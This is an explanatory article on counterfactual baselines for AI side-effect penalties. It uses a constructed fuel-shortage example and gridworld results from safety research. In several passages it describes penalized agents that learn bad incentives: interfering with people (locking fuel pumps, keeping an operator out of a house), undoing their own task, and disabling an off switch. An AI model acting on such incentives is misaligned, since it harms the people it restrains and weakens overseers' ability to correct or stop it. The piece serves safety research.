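# Counterfactual baselines for separating an AI agent's effects from other people's responses

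## What is a counterfactual baseline, and why do other people's reactions complicate it?

A counterfactual baseline is the comparison world, or the state of that world, used to measure an agent's effects. An effect is the difference between the world in which the agent acted as it did and a world in which it acted differently. Only the first world actually happens, so anyone measuring the effect has to construct the second, and the result depends on how they construct it. The agents here are AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of actions in pursuit of a task. Much of what follows from their actions comes about through people who see what the agent did and respond.

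The idea predates AI. In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that a cause makes a difference, which must be "a difference from what would have happened without it". On his account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), we normally construct the alternative history by keeping the past fixed until just before the event, removing the event, and letting things continue under the actual laws of nature. Such a history is called a branching counterfactual, and the moment it departs from the actual past is its branch point. For example, if Gretta had not cracked an egg at eight o'clock, she would not have eaten it for breakfast. We can work that out from physics and habit, but they are much less help in working out what would have happened without a message that a whole town has read.

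### A notice about fuel

A constructed example makes the arithmetic visible; its figures come from no real market. An AI agent may post a notice that fuel will run short (A = 1) or post nothing (A = 0). Customers may then rush to buy (B = 1) or carry on as usual (B = 0). The hours of disruption are

Y = 2A + 6B + 2AB.

| | No rush | Rush |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 0 hours | 6 hours |
| Notice | 2 hours | 10 hours |

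A rush has probability 0.1 without the notice and 0.6 with it. The expected disruption is therefore 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 hours without the notice and 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 hours with it. The difference of 6.2 hours is the total effect of the notice, which includes every route by which the action changes the outcome. Some of those hours result from the customers' choices, and finding out how many requires a separate calculation.

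### Interventions and structural causal models

The probabilities 0.1 and 0.6 describe what happens when somebody sets A. The frequencies in a log of past days may be different. Suppose a late tanker both prompts the agent to post a notice and starts drivers talking. Rushes would then be more common on notice days even if nobody read the notices. An intervention removes this confusion by setting a variable in a way that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. If we intervene to block the notice, the tanker is still late. The fuel example assumes there is no such common cause.

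A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to show how an intervention works in a simple model without noise. The flame equals the gas level times the igniter (1 if pressed), and the meat cooks according to the flame. With the gas on high, the meat comes out well done. To find out what a low flame would have done, one replaces the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and solves the model again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level stays high because the intervention affects only variables that depend on the flame.

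For the fuel example, let U be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1 that represents the town's mood, with low numbers for nervous days. Customers rush if U is below 0.6 when there is a notice, and only if U is below 0.1 when there is none. Now take one particular day on which the agent posted, customers rushed and the disruption came to 10 hours. How much would there have been without the notice? *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, defines the answer by a procedure in three steps:

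1. Abduction: adjust the noise to fit what happened. A rush followed a notice, so U was below 0.6.
2. Action: intervene in the model. Set A = 0.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome with the adjusted noise. Customers now rush only if U was below 0.1, which has probability 1/6 given that it was below 0.6. The expected disruption is 1 hour.

On that day, then, the notice made an expected difference of 9 hours, compared with 6.2 on average. The figure of 9 depends on how we model the noise. If customers' mood after a notice is independent of their mood without one, we can't infer anything from the rush that happened about what would have happened without the notice. The expected disruption without it is then 0.6 hours, and the difference is 9.4. Both models reproduce the rush probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 exactly. Hardt and Recht stress that the answer depends on how the noise enters the model,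 and this dependence matters most where the noise represents people's states of mind.

### What counts as doing nothing

To work out what would have happened "had the agent acted differently", we have to specify the different action. An agent's policy is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in each situation. The usual comparison replaces the action the policy chose with a null action, called a "noop" in the literature, which stands for doing nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the noop has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

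In the fuel example, the null action is silence. This seems harmless, but it would seem less so if the agent had posted "supplies normal" every morning for a year, because customers would notice the missing post. Doing nothing can also cause harm when a machine is already moving. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give the example of a self-driving car entering a curve, which would crash if it did nothing.

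One response is to fix the default by agreement. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes that each consequential action of an agent carry an insurance charge equal to its risk minus the risk of a safe default. The parties name the default in the contract beforehand, such as "save draft" for "send email" or "draft payment for approval" for "pay invoice". The operator therefore cannot lower the charge by switching to a riskier default after seeing it. But the charge still depends on which default the parties choose, and Chen acknowledges that it has no unique value until they have fixed the default, the agent's later policy, the measure of risk and the model of the environment.

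Other methods do not compare with inaction at all. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, looks for the step that caused an agent's failure by having the same model decide that step afresh and running everything after it forward again. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining the joint behaviour of several agents, allows the reference policy to be random, inactive or an earlier and weaker version of the agent. The fuel example shows how much hangs on this. If the reference policy posts the notice with probability p, the measured effect of posting is

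6.8 − [6.8p + 0.6(1 − p)] = 6.2(1 − p) hours.

The difference is 6.2 hours if the baseline is silence (p = 0) and 3.1 hours if it is a coin flip over whether to post. It falls to 0.62 hours if the baseline is a fresh decision by an agent that posts nine times out of ten. That last figure is a sensible answer to Shah's question of whether deciding again would have rescued the run, but it would be badly misleading as a measure of what the notice did to the town.

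### Penalty, evaluation, responsibility

Designers use such comparisons as a penalty in training. Krakovna and colleagues write the reward that the agent receives at each step as

r(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>) − β · d(s<sub>t+1</sub>; s′<sub>t+1</sub>),

where r is the reward for the task, s the state of the world, a the action, s′ the baseline state, d a measure of the distance between the two states, and β the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, an agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward is large, but it will not break a vase to save a few steps. A mistake in the baseline is costly here, since training pushes the agent towards whatever lowers the penalty. If the baseline contains no rush and the world does, the agent gains by getting customers out of the queue, by whatever means it has.

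Evaluators make the comparison after the fact. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs by 11 frontier models on 201 simulated office tasks, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved their goal. That benchmark needs no counterfactual because it checks each run against what the user had authorised. To find out which step produced a bad result, however, evaluators need to estimate what would have happened if that step had been different. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the common method, which is to delete or replace one event in the record, execute the rest again, and subtract the new result from the old. This works as long as everything after the changed step can run again. Shah's demonstrations use mock tools and leave real tools with side effects out of scope. An evaluator can restart a language model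 from a saved state but can't do the same with a town's customers, so their part of the comparison has to come from a model of them or from data about other days.

Leaving out what people would do without the agent distorts the evaluation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the threshold between benefit and harm at the value the world would reach if nobody deployed the agent and people carried on. In the paper's toy grid world, this value is about 7.8, of which roughly 4.1 comes from the state of the world on the day of the decision and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. An evaluator who assumed that people would make no further improvements would set the threshold at 4.1 and approve an agent that scored 6, even though people would have done better without it.

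Investigators use counterfactuals to determine responsibility. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats such questions as standard procedure in holding a system to account. After a car hits a pedestrian, for example, an expert might ask what would have happened if the car had driven slower, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road conditions had been different. Only the question about speed concerns the car's conduct. The others show what else the outcome depended on, which may matter just as much to the finding. An investigator also looks at one case whose outcome is known, and so needs a figure for that particular day, something like the 9 hours. A penalty that an agent must weigh before acting can only use a forecast, such as the 6.2.

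### How the problem arose in AI safety

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017, dated 2015), Armstrong and Levinstein try to make a powerful AI safe even when its goal is crude. The AI maximises u − μR, where u is the goal, R is a penalty for changing the world and μ is the penalty's weight. The baseline is the world in which the AI is never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

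People's reactions complicate the scheme. A footnote in the paper concedes that if the signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon contain one. The paper also suggests sealing the AI off so that nobody can see whether it is running, because people would otherwise react to its mere existence. In another example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day and thereby tips a very close election. The paper doesn't call this high impact, because it counts only effects that are foreseeable in advance and nobody could have predicted this one. The fuel notice would still count, because it raises the chance of a rush from 0.1 to 0.6 in a way that anyone could foresee.

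Amodei, Olah and colleagues discussed this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) under "side effects", the damage an agent does to things its goal leaves out, such as a vase in the path of a robot moving a box. They pointed out that a penalty on distance from the starting state would make an agent resist all change, including change caused by other agents. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened under a passive policy avoids this, but they noted that suddenly stopping is not always passive, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. They suggested that a known safe policy might be a better baseline than inaction.

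Taylor and colleagues (2016) raised the objection that bears most directly on other people's reactions. In their example, an AI that is penalized for impact builds a house for its operator. The operator would normally move in, and living there would change the operator's career and the local economy, all of which counts as impact. The AI can therefore score better by building the house and keeping the operator out. Taylor and colleagues proposed using causal counterfactuals to separate intended "follow-on effects" from other effects, and defined follow-on effects as those causally downstream of achieving the goal. They granted that this doesn't perfectly match what people intend, since a collapse of the house would also be downstream of building it. The fuel notice raises the same problem. If the agent's goal was to inform customers, the rush that nobody wanted is also downstream of achieving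 it.

### When the world branches, and what people do in it

Every baseline requires choosing a branch point, the moment when the comparison world departs from the actual one. If it branches just before the agent posts, the customers have already received the same months of messages, and 0.1 is the right chance of a rush. If it branches on the day the operator switched the agent on, customers never learned to rely on its messages, and a human manager may have been posting notices all along. The chance of a rush could then be higher or lower than 0.1, and the example doesn't include enough information to determine it. The named baselines in the literature (starting-state, initial-branch and stepwise) differ mainly in their branch point, and so do the evaluation methods. Shah's method changes a single step and keeps everything before it, while *MACIE* replaces an agent's actions from the first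 step to the last.

Defining a baseline also requires deciding what people do after the branch point, and there are at least three ways to do this. In the earlier example, the day had a notice, a rush and 10 hours of disruption. The first way is to keep people's reactions as they were, so that customers rush even though there is no notice. The comparison world then has 6 hours of disruption, and the notice accounts for the other 4. The second is to let people react as they would have without the notice, given their dispositions and the mood of the town. Under the model with a single mood, that gives 1 hour of disruption and a difference of 9. *MACIE* uses this second approach, overriding one agent and using a learned model to predict how the others respond.

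Or people may make new plans. Perhaps the chance of a rush without a notice is as low as 0.1 because customers know that the agent warns of shortages and take its silence as good news. If the agent had a known policy of never warning anyone, they would learn nothing from its silence, and some would keep their tanks full as a precaution. The modeller then can't rely on their old dispositions and needs an account of how customers form their habits. How much this matters depends partly on the branch point, because customers would have no reason to rethink their plans after a single missing notice but would after a year without notices.

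## Where should the comparison world branch off?

Research on side effects has three standard baselines, and they differ in how much of the agent's own history they keep. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the state of the world at time t. Let s<sub>t</sub><sup>(k)</sup> be the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had followed its policy for the first k steps and taken the null action at every later step. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline state s′<sub>t</sub> is one of these:

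| Baseline | s′<sub>t</sub> | The comparison world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | s<sub>0</sub> | The world as it was when the operator switched the agent on |
| Initial-branch | s<sub>t</sub><sup>(0)</sup> | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start |
| Stepwise | s<sub>t</sub><sup>(t−1)</sup> | The world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action |

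Most papers call the initial-branch baseline the "inaction" or "initial inaction" baseline. Suppose the operator starts the fuel agent on Monday and it posts its notice on Friday. The starting-state baseline is the town as it was on Monday, including its stocks and customers. The initial-branch baseline is the town as it would be on Friday if the agent had sent no messages all week. The stepwise baseline is the town as it would be on Friday if the agent had sent its earlier messages but not posted the notice.

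The three baselines require very different things to construct. The starting-state baseline needs only a record of Monday. The initial-branch baseline requires reconstructing what everybody in town would have done over four days that went differently, while the stepwise baseline requires only a short forecast from a situation that someone can observe. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about a forward-looking variant of the stepwise baseline, in which the agent does nothing from now on in the default world. An agent that uses this variant only has to predict what its next actions will cause, without counterfactual reasoning about the past.

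### The baseline and the distance are separate choices

In the penalised reward r − β · d(s; s′), the designer can pair any of these baseline states s′ with any deviation measure d. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a bad baseline and a bad deviation measure produce different kinds of bad behaviour, so it is useful to test them separately. The simplest measure they test is unreachability, which is 1 minus the ease of returning from the current state to the baseline. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

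Relative reachability avoids this by averaging, over every possible state s, how much harder s has become to reach than it would be from the baseline:

d<sub>RR</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>; s′<sub>t</sub>) = (1/|S|) Σ<sub>s</sub> max(R(s′<sub>t</sub>; s) − R(s<sub>t</sub>; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; y) ranges from 0, if the agent can never get from x to y, to 1. Alexander Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measure uses a set of reward functions instead of states. It averages the change in the highest total reward the agent could collect under each function.

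One of the paper's tests shows that moving the branch point can't fix a bad deviation measure. An agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that leaves the box movable. Unreachability gives both options the maximum penalty, because the agent can't restore the exact earlier state after either one. Under all three baselines, agents trained with unreachability put the box in the corner, while agents trained with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route.

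Naiff and Goel call both of the better measures "indexical" because they count a change in the world only if it affects what the agent itself can still reach or achieve. A rush on fuel would count only if it altered those options. For the fuel notice, a simpler choice of d is the difference in hours of disruption, which is what people in the town care about.

### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time, to expose bad baselines. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it walks through the dish's square and knocks the dish off the belt. The designers want the agent to leave the dish alone.

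A starting-state baseline gives the agent a reason to interfere, which means meddling with processes or people to keep the world near the baseline. Once the person has eaten the dish, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and relative reachability counts every such state as a loss. The agent can avoid some of that loss by taking the dish away first. Under the initial-branch baseline, the person eats in the comparison world too, so the agent is not penalized for the meal.

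In the Vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the far end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The agent should then stay put for the rest of the 20-step episode. But the vase breaks in the initial-branch baseline, so an agent that has rescued it can be penalized at every remaining step for the difference, while the reward comes only once. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the points, and putting it back on the belt to break. This is called offsetting, which means that an agent undoes its own effects to return the world to its baseline. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, and the rescued vase is part of the baseline on the next step.

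The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of each action in each state and corrects it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The researchers used a perfect model of the environment to work out the consequences of the null action. They judged the agents by a score that the agents had no access to, where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the behaviour the test is meant to catch. The results are averages over 20 random seeds.

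| | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting-state | 0 with relative reachability or attainable utility; no interference with unreachability | Good with every measure |
| Initial-branch | Near 1 with every measure | 0 with discounted unreachability or discounted relative reachability; others mixed |
| Stepwise | Near 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes the zeros convincing, since none of the eight weights prevented the bad behaviour. The good scores deserve more caution, because a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to tune against. The agents with no penalty also did well in both worlds. In Sushi, the agent mostly left the dish alone without a penalty, but took it away when given a penalty with the wrong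 baseline.

Some results are exceptions. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the Sushi test, but only because the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect behaviour. In the Vase world, some initial-branch penalties don't produce offsetting. "Discounted" versions of reachability count a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while undiscounted versions only record whether the agent can get there at all. An agent holding a rescued vase can still put it back and let it break, so undiscounted relative reachability registers no loss and there is nothing to offset, provided the measure counts only losses. If it also counts gains in reachability, the rescue is penalised and the offsetting returns. Discounted attainable utility, counting only losses, avoided offsetting some of the time, which Krakovna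 and colleagues attribute to the learning failing to converge.

A further experiment let the agent disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. The starting-state baseline passed this test, since no penalty that used it led the agent to disable the switch. With the initial-branch baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they also counted gains. Undiscounted relative reachability therefore can't pass both this test and the Vase test, which it passes only when it counts losses alone. No penalty with the initial-branch baseline passes the tests in all four worlds. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the stepwise baseline passes the other three tests, but the researchers did not run it on the off switch because their implementation assumed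 a deterministic world.

### Two kinds of interference with the fuel customers

The person in the Sushi world eats whatever arrives and never responds to the agent. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent will interfere with what people were going to do anyway. Fuel customers also act in response to the agent, and the initial-branch baseline protects those responses much less.

Let d be the absolute difference in expected hours of disruption, and let the starting state be a day with no disruption. Besides posting or staying silent, suppose the agent can stop customers from buying, perhaps by locking the pumps remotely, and that doing so adds no disruption of its own.

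| What the agent does | Expected hours | Deviation from starting state (0 hours) | Deviation from initial branch (0.6 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent, leaves customers alone | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stays silent, stops customers | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Posts, leaves customers alone | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Posts, stops customers | 2 | 2 | 1.4 |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent gains by stopping customers whether or not it has posted. The initial-branch baseline corrects this only for an agent that stays silent, which is penalized 0.6 for preventing the rush that might have happened without it, just as an agent in the Sushi world would be penalized for taking the dish. Once the agent has posted, its deviation is 6.2 hours if it leaves customers free to react and 1.4 if it stops them. Stopping them therefore reduces the deviation by 4.8 hours, which adds 4.8β to the agent's reward,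 where β is the penalty weight. The agent benefits from any way of keeping customers from the pumps that reduces its reward by less than that. The 2018 online discussion *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* uses "clinginess" for this tendency to restrain people because the agent is penalized for what they do.

The stepwise baseline reverses the incentive. By the time the agent considers locking the pumps, the notice is out in both worlds, so the expected disruption in the comparison world is 6.8 hours. Locking the pumps lowers the actual figure to 2, and the agent is penalized for the deviation of 4.8. If d counted only increases in disruption, the agent would be neither penalized nor rewarded for this reduction. This assumes a forecast of the rush, since customers haven't yet reached the pumps when the agent acts.

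The size of the gain also depends on whether d compares averages or individual days. Naiff and Goel write one version of the penalty as an expected distance, which takes the difference on each possible day and then averages. If the town's mood each day is the same in both worlds, the deviation after posting is still 6.2 hours. But on the one day in ten when customers would have rushed anyway, stopping them takes the world 4 hours below its baseline, and those hours now add to the deviation instead of offsetting the other days. The deviation after stopping them becomes 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2 hours, and the gain falls to 4.0. The agent still has an incentive to interfere, but it is a little weaker.

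### When undoing is welcome

The agent could also return to the initial-branch baseline without locking the pumps, by collecting its reward for informing customers and then posting a retraction saying that supplies are normal. If the shortage is real, the agent has undone what it was there to do, as in the vase example. But if the notice was a mistake, everyone would want it retracted.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, try to distinguish good offsetting from bad. In an example they take from later work by Krakovna and others, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping. Wind through the open door could knock over a vase, so the agent should close the door behind it. Undoing the door's opening is good because opening it was only a means to the shopping, whereas undoing the rescue of the vase on the conveyor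 belt is bad because keeping that vase intact was the purpose of the task. None of the three baselines captures this distinction. The initial-branch baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

One proposed remedy is to keep the initial-branch baseline and reward the agent for every step on which its task remains done, so that it has a reason to leave the vase alone. Lindner and colleagues give three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make harmful side effects worth accepting. Many tasks have no final state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and that a new baseline is needed.

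Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting is desirable, and that even the undesirable kind may do little damage. Reversing a change made long ago is more dangerous because other people may have come to rely on it. For example, a bus company that read the fuel notice a month ago may have signed a contract with another supplier. In the initial-branch baseline the company never signed, and the penalty pushes the agent towards that world however much harm the reversal would do.

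### What would it mean never to have acted?

In the initial-branch baseline, the agent never acted, which can mean two things. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an agent that was never turned on, while Krakovna and colleagues imagine one that is running but takes the null action at every step. Lindner and colleagues point out in a footnote that these aren't the same, because the mere presence of an agent can influence its surroundings. For example, fuel customers who take an agent's silence as good news are already responding to its presence.

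Neither version specifies what people do next, beyond Armstrong and Levinstein's concession that the designers would probably try again. A participant in the 2018 discussion objected that when researchers imagine the idle agent, they usually picture people who "shrugged and went about their lives", and thought the odds of that "pretty slim". People would more plausibly conclude that the design had failed and try another. This leads to a regress, because if the next agent is similar, it too would work out its baseline by simulating what would follow if it did nothing and people adjusted and restarted it. The participant guessed that the chain would probably end with people trying a wholly different kind of agent, in which case the baseline is a world shaped by some other AI. The same participant thought the discussion's step-by-step comparison avoided this problem, which is plausible because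 one missing action gives people little reason to abandon a design.

In the fuel notice example, this could reverse the agent's incentive. Suppose that after an idle week the operator would have installed a different system, which would post the notice on Friday with probability p. The baseline is then 0.6 + 6.2p hours. At p = 0.9 it is 6.18 hours, so an agent that posts the notice and leaves customers alone deviates by 0.62 hours, while one that posts it and stops them deviates by 4.18. Interfering with customers, which previously reduced the deviation by 4.8 hours, now increases it by 3.56. The penalty encourages the agent to lock the pumps only if the baseline is below 4.4 hours, which means p is below about 0.61, so the incentive depends on a guess about what the operator would have installed instead.

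Armstrong and Levinstein also saw a problem in the opposite case, where people learn that the AI did act. News that it had done anything at all might spread and affect later AI development, economic policy or philosophy. They wrote that if the AI can foresee this, there may be no safe setting of the penalty, because the AI will either do nothing or have a large impact. One of their suggestions is to add a substitute to the baseline. A human, a chatbot or another source of messages sits in the sealed box with the AI and answers if the AI stays off. A coherent message is then no longer a sign that the AI is running, so people have nothing new to react to. However, the penalty now pushes the AI to imitate the substitute perfectly and do nothing more, so the designers have to specifically exempt the result they want.

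In another version, the agent steps aside and a person decides. Marklund and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human, where the reference value is what an agent that always did so could expect to achieve. An advantage of this baseline is that it could really happen. But it measures the agent against the person's judgement, so if the fuel company's manager would have posted the same notice, the agent's deviation is zero however long the queue gets.

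### The baselines in work of 2025 and 2026

Slides from a talk by Krakovna (Future of Life Institute, 2019) list "How to define inaction outside toy environments?" as an open question. Two years later, Lindner and colleagues still considered designing a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control an open problem. When a driving agent takes over a moving car from a human, even the initial-branch baseline can begin with a crash. An expert can write a safe default policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

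Researchers still use these baselines, mostly in the stepwise form, and the work closest to the original experiments still uses gridworlds. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, on boards inspired by the Chinese story of a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. They considered all three baselines and rejected the starting state because it can penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, and the initial branch because penalties for a single action can keep accumulating.

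With a stepwise penalty, 99.5% of the vats survived in the simplest layout, against 3.8% without it. When the vat in the agent's way had a person inside, the agent with the same penalty left the person there in 99.7% of episodes. Doing nothing also leaves the person in the vat, so under this baseline the agent incurs no penalty for failing to rescue them. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate term for the person's situation, which brought the rescue rate to 99.8%. The trapped person never moves, so these experiments involve no reactions.

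*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses attainable utility in a mathematical theory of agents that accept correction and shutdown. Its null action leaves the world exactly as it was, whereas the world would keep changing during a real pause. The agent cannot choose this action, which exists only in the calculation. In the comparison world, nobody changes anything, including the human overseer. The actual outcome includes the human's reply, so any change the human makes in that round counts towards the agent's deviation. In a world with more people, this would bring back the sushi problem.

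Other recent work has moved beyond toy worlds by letting the designer name the default. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalise language-model agents working on software repairs and text-based games for departing from a default action in each state, such as deferring or doing nothing. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the outcome minus β times a rate of harm relative to a reference action, which the designer specifies or takes from a baseline policy. Its medical example is surgery on early-stage patients, which may leave them worse off than a less invasive option, so the natural comparison is with another treatment. Chen uses a null action to decide which steps of a commercial agent need insurance. A payment or an email needs it if, compared with the null action, it changes the probabilities for some outside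 record or party and the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change by itself.

All five compare a single action with a default taken from the same state, and none uses the initial-branch baseline. They therefore don't need an estimate of what people would have done over a week or a year without the agent.

The office benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses no comparison world. It checks an agent's changes against what the user had authorised. In 7.6% of runs, an unauthorised change was visible to people outside the workspace, such as an unwanted invitation to a business partner. The benchmark records only that the invitation went out, so it needs no assumption about how the partner would respond, but it also can't distinguish a harmless invitation from one that makes the partner cancel a trip.

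## What does a step-by-step comparison miss?

A stepwise comparison scores each action by the state one step later, but many effects take longer to appear. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is falling but still whole, so the agent gets no penalty. When the vase hits the ground, the comparison world branches off from a moment when the vase was already in the air, so it breaks there too and the agent is never penalized.

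People's reactions are also delayed effects. After the fuel agent posts its notice, customers need time to read it and drive to the pumps. If the penalty scores the notice before they react, it counts only 2 hours, the notice's effect on a day without a rush. Once customers are queuing, the comparison world already includes both the notice and the queue, so the penalty misses the other 4.2 hours of the total effect, which arise only when customers rush.

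### How an inaction rollout works

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing from then on. The penalty for an action then takes three steps to compute:

1. Take the state that the action led to, and the state that the null action would have led to.
2. Use a model of the environment to run both forward, with the agent taking the null action at every later step.
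3. Compare the two forecasts, and charge the agent now for the difference.

With the falling vase, one forecast soon shows the vase broken and the other shows it whole, so the agent receives a penalty when it lets go.

Turner's original method compares the forecasts at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues use a weighted average over all later steps instead. If V(s) is the value of state s on the chosen measure, and s<sub>t+k</sub> is the state k steps into the rollout, the rollout value is

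RV(s<sub>t</sub>) = (1 − γ) Σ<sub>k≥0</sub> γ<sup>k</sup> V(s<sub>t+k</sub>).

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The penalty compares the rollout values of the two states.

In the fuel example, let V be the expected hours of disruption so far, and suppose customers react m steps after the notice. The forecasts differ by 2 hours until then and by 6.2 hours from then on, so the agent pays for

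2(1 − γ<sup>m</sup>) + 6.2γ<sup>m</sup> = 2 + 4.2γ<sup>m</sup> hours.

With one step per hour and γ = 0.99, this comes to 5.3 hours if customers react after a day and 2.8 if they react after a week. A rollout that compares the two worlds once, after the rush, counts the full 6.2 hours. Naiff and Goel list forecast length as a problem for this kind of baseline because a short forecast leaves out slow reactions.

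A longer forecast has its own drawback. Lindner and colleagues point out that many real environments are chaotic, so almost any action eventually leads to a very different state, and the agent is penalized for everything it does. If the penalty has a large weight, the agent does nothing, and if the weight is small, the agent may cause real harm. They consider this a serious problem when ordinary actions such as moving around have these consequences, but less serious when only unusual actions such as firing a weapon do. A coarse measure like total hours of disruption helps because it ignores which customer ends up at which pump, but a notice could still change the total in ways nobody can forecast a month ahead.

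The forecast also assumes that the agent stops after its current action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the rollout, cannot prepare for its landing. Suppose the fuel agent plans to follow its notice with a second message giving the next tanker's arrival time, which lowers the chance of a rush from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected disruption is then 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 hours, or 3.8 more than with silence. But the rollout leaves out the second message, so the agent is penalized for 6.2 hours when it posts the notice. When it sends the second message, the expected disruption is 6.8 hours in the comparison world and 4.4 in the actual world, so a penalty on absolute differences adds another 2.4. The total penalty is 8.6 hours, more than twice the plan's actual effect of 3.8.

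Lindner and colleagues suggest running the forecast with the agent's own policy instead of inaction. In Naiff and Goel's version, the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps, and the penalty comes from comparing the whole plan with doing nothing over the same period. The penalty for the two fuel messages would then be 3.8 hours. This is in effect a short initial-branch baseline that restarts with each plan, so it also brings back the incentive to offset within that period.

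### Effects the agent has already paid for

If the penalty counted only increases in disruption, the second message would cost nothing. The agent would still have no reason to send it, because it has already paid for the rush and gets nothing back for making one less likely. Krakovna and colleagues show the same flaw in the door example from the previous section. On its way to the store, the agent can close the front door behind it or leave it open, in which case the wind knocks over the vase. If we count the loss of the vase as 1 and ignore the door itself, the charges are:

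| | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, on opening the door | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, afterwards | 0 | 0, or 1 if the penalty also counts gains |
| Initial-branch, on reaching the store | 1 | 0 |

When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, and the agent receives a penalty. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so letting it break adds no further penalty. Under the initial-branch baseline, the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so closing the door avoids the penalty.

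In Krakovna's driving version, an agent has to drive along a straight road to reach a reward at the end. Once it accelerates, the car keeps moving at constant speed unless the agent does something. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The rollout penalizes the agent for the pedestrian's death when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. From then on, hitting the pedestrian is the default, so driving through the red light adds no penalty, while braking probably would. The initial-branch baseline compares the outcome with one where the car never set off, which gives the agent a reason to stop.

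The researchers trained no agents on either case. They didn't need to, because the results follow from how the penalty works, but the results don't show how often real tasks are structured this way. This structure seems likely to be common where people are involved, because people often react slowly enough for an agent to change course before they do.

### When doing nothing means a crash

Rollouts also rely on the null action being a sensible default. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that an agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash in the comparison world would spill the coffee anyway. In a comment on the forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna describes the opposite error on the same road. The agent can be penalized for steering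 at every bend, because each turn of the wheel prevents a crash that happens in the comparison world.

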